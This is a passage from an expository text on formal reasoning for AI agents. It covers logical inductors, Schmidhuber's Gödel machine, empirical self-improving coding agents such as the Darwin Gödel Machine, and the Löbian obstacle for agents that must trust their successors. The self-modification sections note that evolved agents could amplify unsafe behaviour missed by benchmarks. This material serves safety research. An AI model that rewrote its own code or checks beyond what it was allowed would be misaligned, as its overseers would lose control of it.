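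No program can approach coherent beliefs about arithmetic in the limit. An ideal reasoner with such beliefs is certain of a general statement whenever it is certain of every instance. If a program p never halts on input x, each statement "p does not halt on x within t steps" is provable, so the reasoner is certain that p never halts on x. If p does halt on x, that is provable too. The reasoner is therefore right about whether p halts on each input, and by the same principle it is right about whether p halts on all inputs. A program that approached these beliefs could round its estimates to 0 or 1 and converge to the right answer to that last question, which is not limit-computable.

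### Prices and traders

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, gave up coherence at any finite time and eventual certainty about general statements. They treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents expresses a probability of 70%. Each day a program publishes new prices, and anyone may buy or sell at them. Meanwhile, a slow *deductive process* reveals theorems. By day n, for example, it might have revealed everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.

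A *trader* is a program that places an order each day. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n³. The order is a formula that takes the prices so far, including today's, and gives the number of shares to buy or sell. The formula must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price makes only a tiny change in the number of shares.

Some shares never pay out, because the theory neither proves nor refutes the sentence. A trader's holdings are therefore valued in every *plausible world*, meaning every way of calling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems revealed so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, across all days and plausible worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A *logical inductor* is a computable series of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

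The program G from the first section never halts, but the theory cannot prove this. Suppose a share in "G halts" costs 20 cents and a share in "G never halts" costs 30 cents. A trader can buy ten of each for $5. Together the shares are worth $10 in every plausible world, even though the theory can never prove which ten are worthless. If prices stayed at these levels, the trader could repeat the purchase every day and exploit the market.

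Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had defended coherence with a similar argument, that a clever bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone with incoherent beliefs. Their bookmaker may use any logical fact, however hard to discover. Garrabrant and colleagues count only the bets that an efficient program can find, which makes the standard achievable. They proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents this theorem as a partial answer to the old philosophical problem of how to judge the beliefs of a reasoner who doesn't know everything that follows from them.

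### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm for day n simulates the traders and chooses prices that they cannot profit from:

1. Take the first n traders on a list of all efficient traders.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Shrink any order that could cost a copy more than its budget in some plausible world.
3. Add up the orders of all the copies, giving the kth trader's copy with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b).
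4. Search for prices at which the combined order gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world, and publish them.

No program can decide in general whether another program is efficient, so the first step pairs each program on the list with a polynomial time limit. If the program exceeds the limit, it places no order that day.

The search in the fourth step succeeds because of a fixed-point theorem. The proof uses a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the combined order would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the order would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. The rule is continuous because the orders are, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At these prices, the combined order buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot gain in any world. The exact prices may be irrational,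 but a program can find fractions close enough to keep the gain below 2^(−n).

Over all days, the combined order gains less than $1/2 + $1/4 + $1/8 + …, which is $1. If an efficient trader exploited the market, one of its copies would do so too. The combined order would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains, while all the other copies together could cost it at most $2, so its own gains would also be unlimited. This contradicts the $1 limit.

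Garrabrant and colleagues give no bound on the running time, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and tries prices. The program searches by trial and error. With 50 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ possible price lists, and checking one can require going through 2⁵⁰ combinations of true and false.

### A sentence about its own price

For each day n, let χ be the sentence "the price of χ on day n is below 50 cents". The techniques behind Gödel's theorem make it possible to write this sentence in arithmetic. A confident price would be wrong, because χ is false if its price is 99 cents and true if its price is 1 cent. If traders could buy whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would balance their orders. This strategy is ruled out because orders must vary continuously with the price, and here they would jump at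 50 cents.

A permitted trader might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and change its order steadily in between. If this is the only trader, the price that balances the market is exactly 50 cents, where the trader does nothing and χ is false. Suppose a second trader notices this and sells a tenth of a share every day, whatever the price. The market now balances at 49.9 cents, where the first trader buys what the second one sells. Since this price is below 50 cents, χ is true and the second trader loses money.

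Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of χ on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. Each χ is definitely true or definitely false, depending on which side of 50 cents the price falls, but the difference becomes too small and too irregular for any efficient trader to exploit. The proportion of true sentences so far keeps returning arbitrarily close to one half. With 80 cents in place of 50, the price approaches 80 cents and the proportion keeps returning to 80%. (A reflective oracle answers such questions by tossing a coin, whereas an inductor's price is a number that a program can calculate.)

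The same sentences show that no logical inductor is as fast as its traders. If a program could calculate the prices in polynomial time, a trader could calculate today's price of χ itself. It would then place a fixed order to buy one share if the price it calculated was below 50 cents, or to sell one otherwise. A fixed order is continuous because it does not respond to the prices. The trader would gain at least 50 cents on each bet. It would wait for the deductive process to settle each bet before making the next, so it would never risk more than 50 cents and would therefore exploit the market.

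### Halting programs

The theorems about halting concern sequences of programs that an efficient algorithm can write down, one per day, though the programs themselves may run for an extremely long time.

| Programs in the series | Prices on day n |
|---|---|
| Every program halts | "The nth program halts" approaches $1 |
| No program halts, and the theory proves this for each one | "The nth program halts" approaches 0 |
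| No program halts, but the theory may be unable to prove it | "The nth program halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0, for every computable f |

The first result holds even if the nth program takes 2^(2^n) steps, so the prices can be right long before anyone could check them by running the programs. This is because a trader could exploit the market if prices kept falling below 99 cents. It would buy a share in "the nth program halts" on day n if the price was below 99 cents, wait until the deductive process confirmed the statement, and then look for the next bargain. Each purchase would gain at least 1 cent, and the trader would never have more than $1 at stake.

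If no efficient method can predict which sentences are true, the prices settle at the frequency of true sentences instead. Suppose the nth sentence says that some extremely late digit of π is a 7, and no efficient trader can find a pattern in these digits. The price of the nth sentence on day n then approaches 10 cents as n grows, although the price of each sentence eventually goes to $1 or $0.

G belongs in the last row of the table. The price of "G halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0 however fast f grows, but the price of "G halts" never does. A trader could spend 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on, spending at most $1 in all. If the price kept falling towards 0, the total value of these shares would grow without limit in the worlds where G halts, which the theory never rules out. The price of "G halts"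 therefore settles strictly between 0 and $1.

The guesser in the first section, a much simpler program, does better on this point. It outputs "does not halt" until the program in question halts, so it converges to the right answer about G and every other program. But when a program runs for a long time before halting, the guesser is wrong until it halts, while an inductor can learn from earlier programs in the series that the later ones will halt too. An inductor can also be extended to new axioms. Conditioning its prices on any axiom consistent with the theory gives a logical inductor for the theory with that axiom added.

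### Trust in its own later prices

By Löb's theorem, a theory can prove "if this theory proves φ, then φ" only for sentences φ it already proves, which causes problems for agents that rely on proofs. Logical inductors have a weaker kind of self-trust. Today's price of a sentence approaches the price the inductor expects it to have on a given later day, so the inductor never keeps expecting its prices to move in a particular direction.

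Second, suppose we ask for the probability of φ on the assumption that its later price will be above 95 cents. In the long run, the answer is generally at least about 95%, even if φ looks unlikely today. Paradoxical sentences are an exception. If φ says "my price on that later day will be below 50 cents", then φ is false whenever the later price is 50 cents or more, so its probability given a later price above 95 cents should be 0. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the sharp condition with a gradual one, so that a later price only slightly above the threshold partly meets it. The inductor then trusts its later prices in general but can still predict that they will be wrong about a paradoxical sentence.

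An inductor's confidence that its theory is consistent is also limited. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for every computable function f, the probability assigned to "no contradiction has a proof of at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. The probability assigned to "Peano arithmetic is consistent" converges to a value strictly below 1, because the theory cannot prove that sentence.

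### Guarantees without a date

None of these theorems constrains the prices on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on the 23rd day are set to 0. This is also true if all its prices on the first billion days are set to 0.

A program also can't calculate how long to wait, for much the same reason as with the guesses about AIXI's actions. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence and every margin ε, a day after which the price stays above 1 − ε if the sentence is provable. A price of 1 − ε or less after that day would then show that the sentence is unprovable. This test would eventually identify every unprovable sentence, because the price of such a sentence settles below $1. Combined with a search for proofs, the test would decide which sentences Peano arithmetic can prove, and therefore solve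 the halting problem.

The inductor's limiting prices are coherent and give the axioms probability 1, so by the theorem at the start of this section no program can compute them. They are limit-computable, like the predictions of Solomonoff's prior. They predict data at least as well as that prior, up to a constant factor, and they also give positive probability to the set of all complete and consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic. Solomonoff's prior cannot do that, because if it did, a program that approximates it from below could produce such an extension by tossing coins, with positive probability.

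Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests logical induction for an agent that meets an unfamiliar program and needs some confidence about what that program will do before a proof is available. The theorems support this for a long series of opponents that an efficient method can generate, but they guarantee nothing about the probability the agent assigns on a given day in a single meeting. The agent also cannot focus the algorithm on its current opponent, because the algorithm works through traders and sentences in a fixed order.

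### Actions the agent never takes

An agent could use the prices to choose between actions by comparing the rewards it expects from each. Suppose going left always gives a reward of 0.5 and going right would always give 1. The agent estimates the probability that going right gives 1 by dividing the price of "I go right and receive 1" by the price of "I go right". If these prices are 0.001 cents and 0.1 cents, the estimate is 1%, so the agent goes left.

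The agent is a program, so once it has gone left, the statement that it went right on that day is provably false. If it goes left every day, both prices approach 0. Their difference then vanishes, as the theorems require, but their ratio can stay at 1% for ever. A trader who knows that going right pays 1 cannot correct the estimate. Shares in "I go right and receive 1" never pay out, and the proceeds from selling the opposite claim can shrink so fast that their total stays small. The agent's mistake prevents the evidence that would correct it from appearing, as with the agents of Meulemans and colleagues, which never create an opportunity because they expect to waste it.

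Garrabrant and colleagues leave this problem open in a more general form. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. After Andrew Wiles's proof, any conclusion follows from that assumption by logic alone. An inductor may give reasonable answers to such questions before the deductive process reveals the proof, but nobody has shown that it must.

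One remedy is for the agent to occasionally go right, say on 1% of days, chosen by a calculation that no efficient trader can predict. The price of "I go right" then stays near 1 cent or above, so as the difference between the two prices vanishes, their ratio has to approach 1, and the agent learns that going right is better. But the agent must keep trying actions it considers bad, and one of them could be disastrous.

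In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer defined a rational agent with limited computing power partly by how it tests hypotheses. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. It must test infinitely often every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to earn high rewards, and follow those that yield the rewards they predict. This guarantee, too, applies only in the long run.

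## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself after a proof

A logical inductor gives an agent probabilities to act on while it waits for proofs. By contrast, the Gödel machine described in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected reward. AIXItl also relies on proofs, but its proof searcher is fixed and can never become faster, whereas a Gödel machine can rewrite its proof searcher too. Serious Science's lecture *Gödel Machine* presents the design as a formal version of I. J. Good's 1965 remarks about an "intelligence explosion" through self-improving machines.

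### From a proof to a rewrite

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. The *solver* interacts with the environment and earns rewards. It can be any learning program, even a poor one. The *searcher* looks for proofs about the whole machine, including itself. It starts from the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability, together with axioms about the machine and its situation:

| Subject | Example of an axiom |
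|---|---|
| Hardware | Unless a jump is due, the instruction pointer goes up by 1 at each step |
| Initial code | Bits 7 to 9 of the memory are 010 at step 1 |
| Rewards | The total reward rises by 3 whenever the input is 11 |
| Environment | Some computable probability rule generates the inputs |
| Utility | The goal is the highest expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life |

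The machine can contain a full description of its own code, because a program can always obtain its own text. A rewrite then happens as follows:

1. The searcher runs a short program called a *proof technique*, which writes a proof line by line. Each line is an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines, or a reading of the machine's own memory. The machine has no instruction for adding any other kind of line, so no invalid step can enter a proof.
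2. The proof technique also writes a candidate rewrite called *switchprog*, a program that would change the machine's code.
3. The searcher checks whether the last line of the proof is the *target theorem* for this switchprog and some time t₁.
4. If it is, and t₁ has not yet arrived, the machine sets a bit called the *switchbit* from 0 to 1. Once t₁ has passed, it hands control to switchprog, which may replace the solver, the searcher or both.

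The target theorem is the inequality

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

Here s(t₁) is the complete state of the machine at time t₁, Env(t₁) is the state of the environment, and u is the utility. The left side is the expected reward if the machine runs switchprog, and the right side is the expected reward if it keeps its current code and continues searching. The theorem specifies a time because checking a proof and switching take time, and a rewrite that is useful now may be useless later.

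The searcher tries proof techniques in phases. In phase i, it gives each technique w up to 2^i · P(w) steps, where P(w) is a probability that is higher for shorter techniques. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most about 2^i steps. A technique with probability 2^(−20) that needs 1,000 steps finishes in phase 30, after about 2 billion steps at most. Running the right technique from the start would be about 2 million times faster, but nobody knows in advance which one that is. The machine may later prove that a different search order would serve it better, and switch to it.

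### Better than any rewrite it might find later

Schmidhuber proved in his *global optimality theorem* that if the axioms are consistent and the machine has proved a target theorem about a switchprog, running that switchprog has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. His proof is that if the switchbit stays at 0, the searcher continues and may make any rewrite it finds later, so the right side of the target theorem includes the benefits of all those rewrites. When the machine proves that the left side is larger, it has therefore compared the present rewrite with all of them.

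Suppose a machine has 100 steps left to run and receives a reward of 1 per step. One rewrite would double the reward per step but delete the searcher, for a total of 200. If the searcher would otherwise find a rewrite worth 10 per step after another 10 steps, waiting yields 10 + 900 = 910, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false. A rewrite that doubles the reward and leaves the search undisturbed yields 20 + 900 = 920, and its target theorem is true. A machine that accepted any immediate improvement might adopt the first rewrite and lose most of its possible reward.

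The left side also counts everything the rewritten machine will do, including its later rewrites. A rewrite that adds no utility by itself can therefore pass if it makes better rewrites easier to find. The machine may replace its utility function, but only if it proves that doing so is better according to its current one.

A rewrite is "globally optimal" only relative to the rewrites that this searcher would find from these axioms, so a far better program may exist that the searcher would never find. The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. It assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still imply false statements, so the conclusion is reliable only if the axioms are true.

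### Improvements that the machine never makes

By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every rewrite whether it is an improvement. Consider a rewrite that first runs some program M to the end and then starts a better solver. If the machine runs forever and only its long-run average reward matters, this rewrite is an improvement exactly when M halts. The Gödel machine avoids having to decide every case by rewriting itself only after it finds a proof of a target theorem, and a program can always check a proof. But the search for a proof may never end. If no target theorem has a proof, the solver never changes and still has to share the computer with the proof searcher.

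Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem covers infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets only a limited number of events in its lifetime. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that definitions of AI should use only finite sets, which are adequate for a finite universe. In a world with computable probabilities, a finite life does remove the undecidability, because a program could calculate both sides of the target theorem. But a direct calculation would have to follow the rest of the machine's life through every possible course of events, which would usually take too long to finish before t₁.

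The machine can avoid this calculation when a shorter argument shows which side is larger. If a rewrite makes part of the searcher twice as fast and takes almost no time to carry out, the machine may prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating either utility. Schmidhuber gives another example that starts with AIXItl as the solver, which must complete an enormous search before its first action. If the axioms imply that pressing a lever always gives the highest reward, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon AIXItl's search and start pressing the lever.

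Incompleteness causes a different problem, but only for some utility functions. When the utility depends on an entire infinite future, a target theorem can be true but unprovable. With discounted rewards and computable probabilities, a program can calculate both sides of the theorem to any precision, so if the left side is larger, a long enough calculation proves it.

Suppose the utility is 1 if the machine never receives a penalty and 0 otherwise. The machine will receive a penalty if it stays in its current room. In the only other room, a computer runs the program G from the first section, which searches for a proof from the machine's axioms that G never halts. The machine will receive a penalty there only if G halts. If the axioms are consistent, G never halts, so moving is better. But a proof that moving is better would also prove that G never halts, which the axioms cannot prove if they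 are consistent, so the machine stays and receives the penalty.

Schmidhuber concedes that the machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, but adds that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". He understates what people can do. A person who trusts the axioms can see that G never halts and would move to the other room. The machine may add an axiom to its list, but it must first prove from the old axioms that the addition is useful. People also adopt many improvements because they worked in trials. A Gödel machine can learn from trials too, but only if it can prove from its axioms what the results imply for its future.

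Rewriting its own code doesn't free the machine from these limits. As Lu points out, if a program can simulate the searcher and the machine's access to its environment, one fixed program can simulate the whole process, including every rewrite. Löb's theorem poses a further obstacle. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) argue that the machine will struggle to prove any target theorems, because it cannot prove that its own proof system is consistent.

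### Proofs from false axioms

A valid proof doesn't guarantee that a rewrite is an improvement if the proof relies on a false axiom about the world. Suppose the axioms state that a lever will always give a reward, but somebody is going to disconnect it tomorrow. The machine may prove that it should press the lever as fast as possible forever and delete its proof searcher to save time. Schmidhuber describes this deletion as the right choice in an environment that really is this simple. Here, it removes the part that could have found a better plan after the lever stopped working.

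An observation can contradict a false axiom. If an axiom rules out a certain input and that input then arrives, the machine can prove both that it arrived and that it did not. Every statement follows from a contradiction, including the target theorem for a rewrite that erases the whole machine.

Schmidhuber's remedy is to use probabilities, because an axiom that gives an input a probability of 0.002 isn't contradicted when that input arrives. He also accepts that physical hardware makes errors, so the most realistic version of the machine would have statements that are true with some probability instead of certain theorems. The machine would still have to take those probabilities from its axioms, which could be wrong.

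### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on an implementation at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, and by 2011 they had built a virtual machine to run it. Steunebrink described the project in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their system, Sleight, lets a program read and change its own source code, its variables and its list of calls in progress. Sleight divides the program's work into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them, so on an ordinary desktop computer the program has about 50 million opportunities per second to inspect itself.

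Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved, but the proofs still needed work. The team was still encoding the rules by which Sleight runs programs, so that a program inside it could reason about them, and Steunebrink named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. Nobody knew how well existing theorem provers would work on code that was running at the same time and included the prover itself. Steunebrink was also "not too optimistic" about starting such a machine and waiting for results, and thought that people might have to raise AI systems more like children, with regular tests and corrections.

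No full implementation followed. To prove that a change to a modern AI agent is beneficial, one would need both a better theorem prover and true axioms about how a large neural network will behave on future tasks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They argue that, for most changes to an AI system, it is impossible in practice to prove that the change is beneficial. For example, a new testing tool that helps a coding agent in one setup may confuse it in another.

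Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model never changes. The agent improves itself by editing the program around it:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
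2. The parent examines the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. It adds the agent to the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Rice's theorem does not rule out these tests, because each run has a strict time limit, so every test ends. The theorem would apply if one asked whether an agent will do well on all possible tasks.

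Over 80 rounds, or about two weeks, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Gains were smaller when the original agent made all the changes or when the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents.

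The improvements carried over to another language model. The system had run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and when Zhang and colleagues switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot did only slightly better than the original on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with 20.0%.

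Test scores can also be misleading. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full set. Some drop is expected, because an agent that solves 30% of tasks on average will often score 6 or 7 percentage points higher or lower on a sample of 50, and the search tends to select agents that got lucky scores.

The system gives up the Gödel machine's guarantee that every rewrite increases expected utility over the whole future. It relies instead on a score, which measures performance only on the tasks tried so far. Zhang and colleagues have to assume that an agent that gets better at these tasks also gets better at improving itself, which a Gödel machine would have to prove. A Gödel machine also changes its goal only if its present goal favours the change, whereas testing preserves only the behaviour it measures. Zhang and colleagues warn that if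 a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify bad behaviour. They ran the agents in isolated environments and reported no harmful behaviour.

### Later test-based designs

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change its archive, its rule for choosing parents, or the human-written procedure that turns test records into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes that procedure editable, so that the system can improve how it improves itself, and extends the design beyond coding. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes two other successors from 2026. Group-Evolving Agents combine changes from different branches of the family tree. The Red Queen Gödel Machine adds a reviewer agent, which judges work before the full test and evolves together with the coding agent.

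The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues proposed in 2025, comes closest to the original idea. It chooses parents by the performance of all their descendants instead of by their own scores. An agent that scores poorly but has excellent descendants is then worth developing further, just as a rewrite's value in the target theorem includes the value of the later rewrites it makes possible. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), an agent found this way solved 57.0% of SWE-bench Lite tasks using GPT-5, matching the best human-designed agents.

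Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to every agent's true value as an ancestor could imitate a Gödel machine. That value depends on descendants that do not exist yet, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine must estimate it from the descendants it has already tested. The theorem does not cover decisions based on such estimates.

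## Agents that must trust a successor's proofs

A designer who doesn't trust benchmarks may require an agent to prove that each change is safe before making it. But if the changed agent will also act on proofs, the original agent must trust proofs that nobody has found yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff isolated this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A design *tiles* if an agent of that design is willing to build another of the same design. The simplest proof-based design doesn't tile, even when the copy would be safe.

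### One rule for acting and for building

Agent A₁ has a goal G, such as keeping a greenhouse above freezing every night. It reasons in a formal theory T and takes an action b only if T proves "if I take action b, then G". One possible action is to build a successor, A₂, which follows the same rule with the same theory and takes over the greenhouse.

If A₁ could list everything A₂ might do in every situation and prove each action safe, it would have little reason to build A₂. The article *Vingean reflection* draws a comparison with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they had good reason to believe it would play to win because they knew how it searched for moves. The term "Vingean reflection" honours the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and is also the title of a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Soares. MIRI's *New report* (2015),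 which announces the paper, presents Vingean reflection as one part of keeping a self-improving AI aligned with human interests.

A₁ therefore needs a general argument:

1. A₂ takes an action b only if T proves "if A₂ takes b, then G".
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, whichever action A₂ takes, G follows.

A₁ can establish line 1 by reading A₂'s program. (It must also prove that A₂ will take some action, which we can assume.) A person who trusts T would accept line 2 at once, but A₁ has to prove it in T.

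### Löb's theorem

Let □φ stand for "T proves φ". This is itself a sentence of arithmetic, because numbers can encode proofs. If T contains ordinary arithmetic, □ meets three conditions:

- C1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ. A program can check the proof of φ, and T can follow the program's calculation.
- C2: T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). Joining a proof of "if φ, then χ" to a proof of φ gives a proof of χ.
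- C3: T proves □φ → □□φ. This is C1 again, but now T itself proves it.

In 1955 Martin Löb proved that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The proof uses a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Gödel's techniques provide such a sentence for any φ.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | construction of ψ |
| 2 | □φ → φ | assumption |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | line 1 and C1 |
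| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | line 3 and C2 |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | line 4 and C2 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | C3 |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □ψ → φ | lines 7 and 2 |
| 9 | ψ | lines 8 and 1 |
| 10 | □ψ | line 9 and C1 |
| 11 | φ | lines 10 and 8 |

Löb's theorem is surprising because □φ → φ seems like such a weak claim. If φ is Goldbach's conjecture, for example, anyone who trusts ZFC believes that if ZFC proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true. They can believe this without any idea whether the conjecture is true. But ZFC can't prove this conditional unless it proves the conjecture itself.

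If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ means that T is consistent. If T proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose T proves line 2 of A₁'s argument, "whatever T proves is true", for every sentence. Löb's theorem then implies that T proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. An agent that uses T would approve any action.

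A₁ needs line 2 only for sentences of the form "if A₂ takes b, then G". This restriction doesn't help, because Löb's theorem applies to each sentence separately. T would have to prove in advance, for every action b, that G follows if A₂ takes it. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent with a default plan and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if it has a proof that the suggestion is at least as good as the default. To trust a successor that works the same way, T must prove that its own proofs of "this action is at least as good as the default" are correct. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst possible plan.

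The obstacle already appears when an agent only wants help with mathematics. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines an assistant that works in T and reports that it has proved a sentence. The agent now knows that the sentence is provable, but it can't conclude that the sentence is true. It must check every line of the proof, even though it already knows the proof will pass. A₁ can't check its successor's proofs this way, because it must decide whether to trust A₂ before A₂ has found any.

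This is a limit on one theory's knowledge of itself. It doesn't make the safety of A₂ undecidable or unknowable. If T is sound, A₂ is safe, and a stronger theory can prove it. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ with the added axioms "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every φ, and let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way. A chain of three agents can then work as follows:

| Agent | Theory | Successors it can approve by the general argument |
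|---|---|---|
| A₁ | T₂ | agents that use T₁ or T₀ |
| A₂ | T₁ | agents that use T₀ |
| A₃ | T₀ | none |

A₁ doesn't have to examine A₃ separately. Building A₃ is one of A₂'s possible actions, and A₂ takes it only if T₁ proves that it meets the goal. T₂ proves that if T₁ proves this, it is true.

Each successor has to use a weaker theory than its builder, so an agent that is supposed to become more capable loses mathematical strength with each rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares note that an agent starting with T₇ can rewrite itself only seven times in this way. A first agent that uses all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on together can choose any one of them for its successor, even T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but that choice limits the number of further rewrites. The theories are not especially risky, since they are all consistent if ZFC remains consistent when a standard axiom about very large infinite sets is added.

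### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares show that adding an axiom to give an agent more self-trust can go wrong without causing an explicit contradiction. In their example, an agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice again with the same program. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Since it trusts that whatever it proves is true, it concludes that the button will be pressed and that it may wait. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

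Each step in this reasoning relies on the next one, never on an actual press. An agent that uses plain ZFC avoids this mistake because it can't prove that its later proofs are right, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. The same limitation stops an agent from making a harmless rewrite, and any way round it must still prevent endless delay.

Whether an agent can trust a successor's proofs depends partly on the kind of goal it has. Any violation of the rule "never destroy the world" happens at a definite time, whereas no single moment shows that a button will never be pressed. Fallenstein and Soares report an earlier result of Fallenstein's that uses this difference. There is an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves that the next is right about every statement of the form "for all t, C(t) holds", where a program can check C(t) for each t. "Up to time t, the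 AI has not destroyed the world" is such a condition if a program can compute how the world develops. An agent can keep approving rewrites forever by moving to the next theory each time. "The button will be pressed at some time" has the wrong form, so these theories do not prove that their successors are right about it.

Discounted rewards also fit the required form. After t steps, the remaining rewards total at most a known amount that shrinks towards 0 as t grows, so "this action is at least as good as the default" becomes a claim a program can check for each t. Discounting also removes the agent's reason to delay the press. If a press loses half its value with each step, waiting is always worse than pressing now.

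### A counter with no stated value

Fallenstein proposed another way to let the chain of successors continue, called *parametric polymorphism*, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff included in their paper. It treats the number of remaining levels of trust as an unknown whole number κ. The agent proves that building a successor is safe if the agent can rely on κ levels of trust and the successor on κ − 1. Since neither program contains a value for κ, both can have the same text, and the successor's theory is no weaker than its builder's.

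A participant in the online discussion *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* says that an agent far down the chain never discovers anything about κ, including whether it has run out, and can always build another agent like itself.

The drawback concerns what the agent's proofs mean. If κ is an ordinary whole number, subtracting 1 at each handover eventually gives 0, and a chain that continues past that point has no justification. An endless chain makes sense only if κ is larger than every ordinary whole number. Logic allows theories with such *nonstandard* numbers, but it is hard to see why an agent's safety should depend on one. Weaver finds a nonstandard flavour in both of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions of endless chains and thinks it is probably unavoidable without changing the problem.

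Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a related method, *model polymorphism*, in a theorem prover. The method is meant to verify that a system obeys a safety rule even though it can replace itself, including the part that does the replacing. The basic method lets a theory trust a copy of itself by assuming an axiom about very large infinite sets, but the copy can't use that assumption again. Model polymorphism lets this trust be used repeatedly.

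### Substitutes for truth

The other proposals change the claim "whatever T proves is true". Weaver replaces "true" with *assertible*, meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting the sentence. The axioms include "if A, then A is assertible" but not the converse, "if A is assertible, then A", because the converse would guarantee that every justification is sound, including any that relied on it. The axioms also don't assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

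The resulting theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the theory can't infer A from "A is assertible". Weaver then adds a rule outside the theory that whenever A would permit an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. This lets the agent act on its assistant's report without checking the proof.

Besides letting the agent accept "A is provable" in place of A, Weaver's theory lets it act on some general statements that it can't prove. Suppose a permission depends on "for every n, A(n)". The agent may be able to prove that every A(n) is provable without being able to prove the general statement. For example, let A(n) say that n doesn't encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If n doesn't encode such a proof, T can show this by calculation, and if it does, T proves everything, including A(n). This reasoning can be carried out in T, so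 T proves that every A(n) is provable. But the general statement is equivalent to T's consistency, which T can't prove if it is consistent. In Weaver's theory, the agent can still conclude that the general statement is assertible, which is enough for it to act.

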